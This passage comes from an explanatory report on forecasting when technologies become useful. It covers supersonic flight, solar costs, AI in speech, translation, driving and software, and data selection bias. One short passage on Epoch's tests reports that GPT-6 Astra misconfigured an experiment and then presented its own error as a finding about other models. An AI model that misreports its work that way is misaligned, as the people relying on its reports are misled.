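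A technology that falls short of its threshold can get stuck there because it never reaches the production volume that would make it cheaper. Going from 20 aircraft to the expected 350 is about four doublings of cumulative production. At the 20% learning rate typical of airframe labor, that would have cut the cost of building each aircraft by about 60%. This estimate is rough because engines and materials may not follow the same rate. Building more aircraft also would not have halved the fuel bill.

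Several attempts to bring supersonic travel back are under way, and they address different requirements:

- **Regulation.** In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the speed limit over land with a noise limit, and BNN Bloomberg reports that it aims to finish the rule by mid-2027.
- **Noise.** NASA's experimental X-59 aims to soften the boom. By early June it had reached 95% of the speed of sound in 15 test flights, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026).
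- **Engines.** Boom Supersonic, an American company, ran the core of its own engine for the first time in November, as Kardoudi (2026) reports in *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*.

Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would fly at about 1,800 km/h, slower than Concorde. InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts its capacity at 60 to 80 passengers. Unlike Concorde, it would not use afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. Boom's target for the plane was 2029, but United Airlines CEO Scott Kirby said in October that it would take longer, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

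The first commercial use of Boom's engine core will probably be on the ground. The company plans to build it into a 42-megawatt turbine that generates electricity for data centers, and to sell that turbine before the aircraft engine is ready. The turbine shortage makes it easier for this product to become commercially useful. The tests so far are demonstrations, and they don't show whether Overture can carry passengers at a fare that enough of them will pay.

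### Solar power and the cost of everything except the module

Solar power eventually crossed its threshold on the grid, but later than one would have expected from the price of modules alone. A solar plant also needs inverters, which convert its output to the grid's alternating current, and mounting frames, cables, labor, permits and a grid connection. Analysts usually call everything except the modules the "balance of system", though they sometimes exclude the inverters too.

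Early cost targets for solar power were often set for the module. *Polymer-Fullerene Bulk Heterojunction Solar Cells* (2010) put the price needed for competitive modules at well below €1 per watt. Modules fell to that level by 2013, when they cost $0.82 per watt. But according to IRENA, the average large solar plant commissioned that year cost $3,183 per kilowatt in 2025 dollars, almost five times as much as in 2025.

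A target for the whole system did better. *Electronic film with embedded micro-mirrors for solar energy concentrator systems* (2004) cites a roadmap that called for modules at $1,000 per kilowatt and complete systems at $1,500. The system target is roughly $2,600 to $2,700 in 2025 dollars. IRENA's average system cost fell below that in 2015, at least two years after modules had met their target.

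The lag came from the early years. In the 2004 paper's cost breakdown, modules made up about half to three fifths of a system. By 2013 they made up a little over a third, so their price had fallen faster than the other costs. Over the next ten years, modules became about 72% cheaper and whole systems about 75% cheaper, which fits Baumgärtner and Farmer's finding that the two costs have fallen in tandem over the long run. The gap opened again between 2022 and 2024, when module prices dropped by about two thirds but the cost of a complete plant fell by only 26%. The module and system figures come from different datasets, so these shares are approximate.

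A forecaster who applies the module's rate to the whole system can be off by years. Suppose a system costs $100, half of it for the module, and must fall to a third of that to compete. The module's log cost falls by 0.15 a year and the log cost of the rest falls by 0.05. The system would become competitive in about seven years if all of it improved at the module's rate, but it takes 13 years when the two halves are projected separately. If the other half's cost did not fall at all, the system could never cost less than $50 and would never compete. *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* makes the same objection to published forecasts of how fast solar power will spread.

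In hindsight, we can roughly date when solar power became cheaper than new fossil power. The lifetime cost of solar electricity fell from $408 per megawatt-hour in 2010 to $44 in 2025, or 0.148 a year in log terms. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025) reports that solar in 2024 was on average 41% cheaper than the cheapest new fossil alternative, which puts that alternative at about $75. If both trends had been steady, solar would have matched the fossil alternative's cost in a little over 11 years, around 2021.

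This is a world average, and countries crossed at different times. New solar electricity costs $35 per megawatt-hour in India and $65 in Germany. The cost of building a solar plant fell by 6% in 2025, but the electricity became no cheaper, mainly because borrowing cost more. Dardour and colleagues also report that Chinese manufacturers had been selling modules close to or below cost. European module prices rose by 5% to 14% in the first quarter of 2026. A price that depends on manufacturers selling at a loss can fall below a threshold and later rise back above it, although solar's present lead over fossil fuels is too wide for a rise of that size to reverse it.

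Predicting when solar would become competitive was not enough to predict how quickly people would build it. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated past growth and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, though they cautioned that the extrapolation lacked good error estimates. At the end of 2025 the world had 2,393 gigawatts of solar panels, enough for about a tenth of its electricity and a few percent of all its energy. Annual installations grew by 4% that year, even though solar was already cheaper than new fossil plants in most markets.

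## How AI became useful in speech, translation, driving and software

Forecasting when solar power would compete required a price curve for solar and another for its rivals. AI researchers seldom have either, and instead track scores on fixed tests. Speech recognition, machine translation, driverless cars and software have long enough records to compare headline results with first wide use, and the dates did not match in any of them, although people often assume a system becomes useful when it matches a human score. People were using speech, translation and coding tools years before anyone announced that the tools matched human performance, while driverless cars began carrying paying passengers more than a decade after their celebrated contest wins.

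### Speech recognition

Researchers judge speech recognition by its *word error rate*:

word error rate = (wrong words + missed words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

The best-known test of conversational speech recognition is Switchboard, a set of recorded phone calls between strangers who discuss an assigned topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) traces the history of results on it up to IBM's own system, and later results extend that history.

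| Year | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% |
| 2000 | 19.3% |
| 2004 | 15.2% |
| 2015 | 8.0% |
| 2016 | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 5.5% |

The 1995 and 2004 figures come from different calls than the rest, so the early part of the curve is approximate. Errors more than halved between 1995 and 2000, and then progress slowed. In the early 2010s, error rates of 12% to 14% were still normal, although research groups could by then reach them with much simpler systems. The plateau is hard to date because the US government stopped sponsoring evaluations of telephone conversation in the mid-2000s, and comparable scores became scarce. Deep neural networks ended the plateau. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft trained one on the same data as the older statistical method, and its error rate was 18.5%, compared with 27.4% for the older method.

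Saon and colleagues put the human error rate at about 4% and, judging by the historical trend, expected machines to reach it within a decade. The machine error rate had fallen from 43% to 8% in 20 years, an average of 0.084 a year in log terms. At that pace it would halve again in a little over eight years, to about 4% by 2023. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) gives 4.3% as the best published result, so the extrapolation worked even though the trend included a plateau. The 4.3% overstates the progress, however, because the researchers who achieved it acknowledged that they had tuned their settings on the test and that its speakers also appeared in their training data.

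Microsoft had announced human parity much earlier. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8% for Microsoft's system on the Switchboard test and 5.9% for professional transcribers. The test has about 21,400 words, so the system made about 21 fewer errors. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, the error rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

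Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) measured the human error rate again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Three transcribers listened to the recordings three or four times, and a fourth reviewed their work. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's newest system. On CallHome, which consists of calls between friends, the system therefore made about 50% more errors. It also had an advantage on Switchboard, because 36 of the 40 test speakers appeared in its training data. Microsoft researchers conceded in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that the human error rate is a "moving target". The date at which machines reached parity depends on how carefully the human transcribers worked.

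Useful products came long before this dispute. In 1992 AT&T began using speech recognition to route operator-assisted calls. The system had to recognize only five phrases, such as "collect" and "calling card", and soon handled more than a billion calls a year. Software that took dictation at normal speaking speed went on sale in 1997. Apple put its voice assistant Siri on iPhones in 2011, five years before the parity claim. Users who saw that Siri had misheard them could repeat what they had said.

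Speech recognition still made many errors on other tasks after the parity claim. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from five large technology companies on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Medical dictation was useful only because people reviewed the transcripts. Li Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that raw machine transcripts of doctors' notes had 7.4 errors per 100 words, while the versions that doctors signed had 0.3.

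### Machine translation

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated some 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six grammar rules. One of the organizers, Léon Dostert, suggested that machine translation in important fields might be routine within three to five years. American agencies spent about $20 million on it over the next decade.

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The committee also found no shortage of translators and pointed out that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in about 200 hours. American funding for machine translation then almost vanished for more than a decade.

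ALPAC had compared machine translation with the existing alternatives, which is the right test of usefulness. Its verdict held for about 30 years for general text, but not for narrow jobs. From 1977 the Canadian government used a program called Météo to translate weather forecasts from English into French, and it eventually translated tens of thousands of words a day. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, and human editors corrected the sentences that Météo could not handle.

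Machine translation had no common quality score until 2002, so no performance curve covers these years. That year, IBM researchers introduced BLEU, which scores a machine's translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. The stall after ALPAC is visible in budgets, but nobody knows how much quality improved during that time.

IBM had meanwhile begun building *statistical* translation systems around 1990. They learned from millions of already translated sentences, at first from the records of the Canadian parliament, so nobody had to write grammar rules. Google launched its translation service in 2006 and soon ran it on such a system. The service had more than 500 million users and translated over 100 billion words a day by early 2016, before Google switched it to neural networks later that year.

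Human judges found that the neural system made about 60% fewer errors than the statistical one. The gain in BLEU scores was smaller. On a standard English-to-French test, the best score rose about 13%, from 37.0 in 2014 to 41.8 in 2017. The two comparisons use different systems and texts, but a forecaster who looked only at BLEU scores could easily have missed the largest improvement that users had seen.

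A claim of human parity followed in translation too, when Microsoft reported in 2018 that its translations of Chinese news into English were as good as those of professionals. Its judges had rated one sentence at a time. When Samuel Läubli and two colleagues later showed professional translators whole documents, the translators clearly preferred the human versions. Judges who see only single sentences can't notice some errors, such as a person's name changing from one sentence to the next.

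The remaining translation errors matter most to readers who cannot check them against the original, such as patients who don't read English. In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues ran the discharge instructions of 100 emergency patients through Google Translate. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm.

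### Expert systems

Speech and translation began improving again after their plateaus because researchers found a better method. Expert systems were a method that researchers largely gave up. These programs apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which their builders write after interviewing specialists.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists rated treatment plans for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had written them. In this small sample, they judged MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for those of five Stanford medical faculty members. No hospital put MYCIN into routine use. A doctor had to spend about half an hour typing in answers, most wards had no computer, and it was unclear who would be liable for a mistake.

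XCON, another expert system, did prove worth its cost. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used it from 1980 to work out which parts each customer's order needed. By 1986 it had processed some 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, and the company estimated that it saved about $25 million a year. But XCON was hard to maintain because Digital's products changed constantly, and programmers had to revise about half of its rules every year.

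Companies copied the approach in the 1980s, often on expensive specialized computers whose market collapsed in 1987. Most projects had the same problem as XCON but saved less money. A test score measures a system at one point in time, so it doesn't include the cost of keeping the system correct. MYCIN and related medical systems meet the definition used for abandoned technologies, because their deployment stopped before they were really in use. XCON reached its threshold for one job in one company, and few other jobs turned out to be similar.

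### Driverless cars

DARPA, the US defense research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004. The best one covered about 7 of the 142 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's entry won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 six vehicles completed about 60 miles on a closed course with other traffic while obeying California's traffic rules. The winner, from Carnegie Mellon University, averaged about 14 miles per hour.

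The distance completed had risen 18-fold in 19 months, and many people concluded that little work remained. Google started a driverless-car project in 2009, and its co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford closed its driverless-car subsidiary in 2022, and Tesla's paid service began in 2025, in one city, with an employee in each car.

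Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, started selling driverless rides to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, 13 years after the last DARPA contest.

The contests had measured whether a vehicle could finish a course once, but a taxi service needs a vehicle that almost never fails over millions of miles among pedestrians, roadworks and fire engines. The best-known measure at this stage was the *disengagement*, a moment when a test driver takes over or the system gives up control, which California required companies to report. Waymo reported one disengagement per 1,244 miles in 2015 and one per 29,945 in 2020, but one per 7,965 in 2021, when it greatly expanded its testing in San Francisco. The drop reflected harder streets, which the measure did not adjust for, rather than worse cars.

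In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By then its vehicles had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that regulators also receive and has published earlier versions in a peer-reviewed journal.

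Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Roughly 1.1 to 1.3 Americans die in traffic per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been expected to have one or two fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than people. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 300 successes in a row.

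A single failure can also end a service. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

### Software

In 2021, OpenAI's Codex model, which wrote code from English descriptions, solved 28.8% of 164 small programming problems on its first try and 70.2% when given 100 tries at each. The code-hosting company GitHub built the model into Copilot, a tool that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, and began charging for it in 2022. Over a million people were using it within about a year. GitHub reported that programmers accepted roughly 30% of the suggestions, so the product succeeded even though its users rejected most of them.

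SWE-bench, a harder test from 2023, gives a system a real bug report and the project's full code, then runs the project's own tests on the repair. The best model initially solved 2% of the tasks. By late 2025 the best score was about 81%, on a smaller set of tasks that people had checked for fairness. Progress on the test did not stall, but OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 after finding faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training.

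Over the same period, code completion gave way to *agents*, which edit files, run the program, read the error messages and try again. By early 2026, METR estimated that AI could complete, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert more than a full working day.

Programmers' own impressions were a poor guide to how much AI tools helped. In early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and thought AI was by then probably saving time. It could not say how much, because many developers no longer wanted tasks they might have to do without AI.

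Scores also fall on code that no model has seen. According to Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts at tasks from private company codebases, the best result among eight setups. Each setup attempted ten tasks eight times each, so the score represents 31 successes in 80 attempts. The result is weak evidence about software work in general, because there were only ten tasks and Specific Labs chose them, but it does show how much a score can depend on whose code a system has to work with.

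### High scores and real work in 2026

The research group Epoch AI tested the gap between AI models' scores and their usefulness at work by giving six models 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected each piece of their work or sent it back for changes.

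The models did best on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis, and worse on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capability, met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Although their index scores were nearly the same, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, no better than its predecessor a month before.

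The test is somewhat harsher than it looks. Epoch had removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 already produced an acceptable one on most first tries, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will keep finding that models fail. Charting is an example of how AI tends to cross a usefulness threshold one small task at a time in an office.

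In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) raise a related doubt about three well-known tests of paid digital work. They expect higher scores to go with more practical value. But the tasks are well defined and self-contained, and real work often isn't like that, so a high score would not show that AI could do the whole job.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, measured how reliably 18 models answer easy questions. It used 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five passed 86% of the groups on average when passing meant answering all four questions correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4% on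 the first measure to 73.7% on the second.

The drop is partly arithmetic, because any error rate compounds over 16 tries. If Fable 5.2's mistakes were independent, it would have passed only about 34% of the groups. It did much better because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its recorded tries, which retrying cannot fix. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right, so a retry would help someone who could recognize the right answer.

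The exam includes only questions that at least one model had failed, so its scores understate how well models do on easy questions in general. Four human raters tried one question from each group and were right 90.8% of the time, below the single-try score of the best 12 models. Nobody asked the same person all four questions four times, so the exam does not show that people are more consistent than machines.

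The results do show that the models and people fail differently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, while counting objects was among the easiest subjects for people. In 40% of the failed cases, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A checker is likely to accept such an answer unless they do the count themselves.

### The cost of an error and the cost of checking

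In all four fields, the first product did a narrower job than the headline test measured, or did it under easier conditions. AT&T's system recognized five phrases, and Waymo began in quiet, sunny suburbs. Claims of human parity in speech and translation weakened under a different human baseline or unit of comparison. The fields differ most in what happens after a mistake.

Suppose a person can do a job at cost h. An AI attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and the attempt is good enough with probability p. If a failed attempt is worthless, the person must then do the job after all, and the expected cost is a + c + (1 − p) × h. Trying the AI first saves money when

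p > (a + c) ÷ h

A programmer who needs 3 seconds to read a suggestion and 20 to type the line saves time if more than 15% of the suggestions are good. Copilot's 30% was twice that. A report that takes ten hours to write and six to check needs a success rate above 60%. Epoch's graders accepted none of the models' finished work, so by this formula the models would be useless to them. In practice, a flawed draft still saves some effort, so the formula is too strict for work that a person can repair.

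A safety driver costs as much as an ordinary driver, so in the formula c equals h, and no success rate makes the car worthwhile while he sits in it. The service starts to make money only when the operator removes him, and by then the car has to be about as safe as a person. Waymo can afford remote staff to advise cars that get stuck because each of them can look after many cars. Driving took so long in large part because a driverless car earned nothing even at 99% of the required reliability, while speech recognition and code completion could earn money at every stage of their improvement.

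The formula also leaves out mistakes that get past the check, and these dominate when the checker cannot judge the work.

| Field | Who can check the output | Usual cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The speaker, at a glance | A repeated or retyped phrase |
| Machine translation | Only someone who reads both languages | Small for a menu, serious for medical instructions |
| Driving | Nobody, in the time available | Injury or death |
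| Software | Automatic tests for some faults, a skilled reader for others | From a few seconds' delay to a failed business system |

Machine translation spread quickly even though its users could not check the output, because most of what they translated mattered little. Software varies the most in how easy it is to check. A small function with good tests is nearly as easy to check as a transcript, but a faulty change to a company's billing system may look fine for months.

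### Graded forecasts

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded their median answers as of 2023. Six milestones had arrived late or were overdue, and six had arrived early. The forecasts that AI would win at professional poker in 2019 and write a good high-school history essay in 2023 were exactly right.

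AI wrote simple Python programs, transcribed accented speech and answered open-ended questions four or five years earlier than forecast. It had not yet folded laundry, handled telephone banking or beaten the best players of the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds by the forecast dates.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same questions, and 740 researchers answered. By Alexander's count in 2023, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the new medians, eight of them outside the researchers' own 90% ranges. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median was 2024. Some of the nine had happened before the survey. For example, an AI beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents forecast it for 2027. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that respondents had forecast to be four to ten years away.

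The median forecast moved back three years in the six years between the surveys. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five for a moderately hard task, without working out a date. The wording of the questions also mattered a great deal. In 2016 the median year was 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines doing every occupation.

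The longest-range forecasts have since missed by the most years. The median forecast for AI proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals was 2066 in the first survey and 2037 in the second. AI systems had passed that milestone by 2026, 40 years ahead of the first forecast and 11 ahead of the second. Kelly and colleagues' list of recent gains includes computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Results are also easiest to check in mathematics. Once a proof is in a formal language, a program can verify every step, so a system that fails thousands of times can still be useful if it succeeds once.

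## How failed technologies go missing from the data

Concorde and the expert systems of the 1980s were public failures that historians can describe in detail, but neither appears among the 66 technologies whose costs Farmer and Lafond compiled. Most failures leave far fewer records, because nobody publishes a yearly price for a product that hardly anyone bought.

*Selection bias* occurs when the recorded cases differ systematically from all the cases, and it is called *survivorship bias* when the missing cases are the failures. For example, engineers who inspect returning warplanes see only the damage that a plane can survive. Cases can go missing from technology records at any stage, from the search for data to the grading of forecasts, and these losses do not all bias the results in the same direction.

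### Technologies that somebody thought worth counting

Most of the data behind the cost hindcasts come from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which researchers compiled from published sources. Nagy and colleagues took their series from research articles, government reports and market research, and they acknowledge that they selected technologies based on what data were available. Each series had to describe the same unit throughout and give both cost and production for at least ten consecutive years.

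Testing a long forecast requires a long record, but these conditions favor products that lasted. A product that a company gave up after six years cannot qualify, however carefully the company kept its accounts. Lafond and colleagues warn that the sample is not representative and add that they know of no database with comparable unit costs for all products.

The published literature also covers some industries more than others. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of their 53 improving technologies as chemicals, a category that includes metals. Many of these series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which was then promoting the experience curve to its clients and may have preferred products that fitted it. The series also stop just before the oil price rise of 1973, which made the raw materials for plastics much more expensive. Later years would probably have shown costs falling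 more slowly, or rising.

The production figures also suggest selection. Most products are eventually replaced, yet Nagy and colleagues found few large drops in annual production in their database, which mainly covers products during their years of growth.

Products in decline would help separate Moore's law from Wright's law, because their production does not grow exponentially. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few such cases, so the two laws performed almost equally well in the hindcasts partly because of which products researchers could find.

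One of the methods has trouble with declining products even when data exist. Wright's law needs a figure for everything made before the record begins, which Lafond and colleagues estimate as

earlier production = first recorded year's production ÷ yearly growth rate of production

The researchers dropped electric ranges because production did not grow over the recorded period, so the formula would have divided by zero. For a product with shrinking output, the formula would give a negative number. They also dropped DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology, because it had no production data. Missing data can therefore exclude a major success as well as a failure, though failures are less likely to have data.

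### The 13 technologies that did not improve enough

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they tested whether each one's average fall in cost was distinguishable from zero. The test compares the fall with the noise:

t = average yearly fall in log cost ÷ (volatility ÷ √number of yearly changes)

A high t means chance alone is unlikely to have produced the fall in cost. The p-value is the probability of seeing a fall at least that large if the cost had no trend. Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies with p-values below 0.10 and dropped the other 13. The table shows some of these decisions.

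| Technology | Yearly changes | Drift | Volatility | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon black | 8 | −0.013 | 0.016 | 0.03 | Kept |
| Primary aluminum | 39 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | Kept |
| Ethanol (Brazil) | 24 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.13 | Dropped |
| Corn (US) | 33 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.30 | Dropped |
| Crude oil | 22 | +0.01 | 0.07 | 0.66 | Dropped |
| Nuclear electricity | 19 | +0.13 | 0.22 | 0.99 | Dropped |

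The cost of carbon black, a powder that strengthens tires, fell by little more than 1% a year, but so steadily that t is 2.3. The cost of Brazilian ethanol fell about four times as fast, but so erratically that t is only 1.1. The test therefore removes technologies with erratic costs as well as those with flat costs, and erratic costs are hard to predict.

Nuclear electricity is the clearest case of a cost that rose instead of falling. A drift of +0.13 means a rise of about 14% a year. The cost undoubtedly rose, but the exact rate deserves little weight, because 19 years at that rate would multiply the cost about twelvefold, whereas Farmer and Lafond describe the overall increase as two- or threefold. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last values in a series, so one unusual plant at either end can distort it.

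Dropping these cases does not always make forecasting look easier. One of the 13 dropped technologies was refined cane sugar, which Nagy and colleagues had found among the easiest products to forecast. The median technology's log cost fell by 0.07 a year among the 53 that remained and by 0.06 among all 66.

The timing of the test matters more. Farmer and Lafond applied it to each complete record, including the later years withheld from a hindcast. Suppose a technology's cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten. A forecaster in year ten would have expected the cost to keep falling and been wrong. The full record might show no significant improvement, so the test would exclude the technology and its forecast errors.

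The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond excluded were all established products that people made and sold for years, including gasoline, corn and gas-fired power plants. Restoring them would add technologies with flat or rising costs, but no abandoned ones, because the literature search had missed those before any testing began.

### Cutting the decline out of adoption records

Wagenvoort reports how many cases each step of data cleaning removed, which few studies do. He and his colleagues started with 1,362 series on 339 technologies and used the 120 adoption records that remained to forecast S-curves.

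| Step | Series left | Technologies left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 1,362 | 339 |
| Cut off the years of decline | 1,362 | 339 |
| Require at least 10 data points | 958 | 290 |
| Require growth past 80% of the estimated limit | 668 | 216 |
| Require 5 data points below 35% of the limit | 457 | 155 |
| Keep one series per technology | 155 | 155 |
| Remove unreliable or still-growing series | 121 | 121 |
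| Remove near-duplicates | 120 | 120 |

Cutting off the decline removed about 6,400 of the 56,000 data points but no whole technology. A program transformed each series so that an S-curve would become a straight line, then fitted two straight lines to it and checked for a change from growth to decline. It flagged 306 series. Wagenvoort inspected all of them and overrode the program in 85 cases, mostly to restore years in which a mature technology was only fluctuating.

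He had a good reason for the cut, since an S-curve levels off and never falls. But the cut makes success look more permanent than it was, so the forecasts face an easier test than real ones do. In the cleaned data, the record of coal's share of the world's useful energy (the energy left after conversion losses) ends in 1940, and the record for nuclear electricity ends in 2002. A forecast that a technology will keep its peak share can look accurate if the record ends near the peak.

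Requiring a nearly complete S-curve favors technologies that spread quickly. If two technologies went on sale in 1980, and one took 30 years to reach 80% of its limit while the other took 60, data collected in the 2020s would include only the first. Wagenvoort's forecasts draw on the range of growth rates in the complete records, so they are probably biased toward fast growth.

The same rules also remove young successes, so not every excluded technology is a failure. Wagenvoort dropped some series because they showed no sign of leveling off, including those for lithium-ion batteries and satellite launches. Wagenvoort also dropped carbon capture and storage, which traps and buries carbon dioxide, for the same reason. That series had fewer than 15 data points worldwide.

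In principle, even a failed technology could pass the 80% rule, because the rule measures growth against the technology's own limit, not its backers' hopes. A heating system that spread to 5,000 homes over 20 years and then stopped would count as a complete S-curve if somebody had recorded it. Wagenvoort attributes the bias toward successful technologies to his sources, which concentrate on them.

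He also checked one step of the cleaning by putting back almost all of the 34 technologies he had removed as unreliable or still growing, which brought the total to 154. The forecasts were about as accurate as before, which is good evidence that his judgment calls at this step did not create the result. The check did not include the 184 technologies he had already removed because their records were too short or covered too little of the curve.

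### Why people cite Moore's law

An accurate, complete record can still mislead if people chose it because it was remarkable. The cost of a transistor fell by 0.50 a year in log terms, about seven times as fast as the cost of the median technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample of 53. Only hard disks and DNA sequencing improved faster. Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates's complaint that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". They found that exponential improvement is common but unusually fast in information technology.

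When a technology is picked for its success, part of its lead may be luck. Suppose the costs of 50 technologies all fall at a true rate of 0.07 a year, each with a volatility of 0.07. Over five years of data, each estimated rate has a standard error of 0.07 ÷ √5, or 0.031. The highest of the 50 estimates will typically be about 2.25 standard errors above the true rate, so that technology's cost will seem to fall by 0.14 a year, twice the true rate. Over the next five years, its cost will probably fall at about the average rate for the group.

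Transistors improved much faster than most technologies, and luck does not explain the difference. With 37 yearly changes and a volatility of 0.24, the standard error of their average yearly change is only about 0.04. Because transistors are atypical, forecasts that use Moore's law as the precedent for a new technology will usually be too optimistic.

The same choice can also make progress in general look worse than it is. A measure that became famous for its speed has more room to slow down than to speed up, which weakens the argument of writers who cite the slowing of Moore's law as evidence that technological progress has slowed. A fair comparison would need measures chosen without regard to how well they had done, including some that were stagnant in the 1970s and have improved since.

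The choice of years affects a forecast, as does the choice of measure. The cost of solar modules fell by about 0.10 a year in log terms from 1980 to 2013, but by an average of 0.136 a year if the record starts in 1956. Extending these trends from 2013 to 2030 gives a price of 15 cents per watt with the shorter record and 8 cents with the longer one. In 1956 solar cells had almost no buyers, and starting there builds the steep early fall in price into the forecast. The longer record has more data, which forecasters normally prefer, but the extra years come from a very different business.

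### Events that have not happened yet

A record of forecasts can favor early events even when nobody has discarded any failures. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) examines predictions that something will happen by a certain date. Such a prediction can come true at any time before the date, but it can't prove false until the date has passed.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 inventions a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with every year equally likely. After five years, about 25 will have arrived, and the other 75 forecasts will still be unsettled because those inventions have five years left. A reviewer who grades only the settled forecasts will see that every one of those inventions arrived despite being given a 50% chance, and will conclude that the forecaster was far too cautious.

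Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. He then graded the forecasts at ten successive dates. The forecaster's probabilities looked too low at every date except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

Real forecasts show the same effect. In August 2024 Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The deadlines for 35 of these questions were still in the future. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 questions raised the frequency of events, compared with what the forecasts implied, by 1.47 percentage points. That error is small, but it came from under 2% of the questions.

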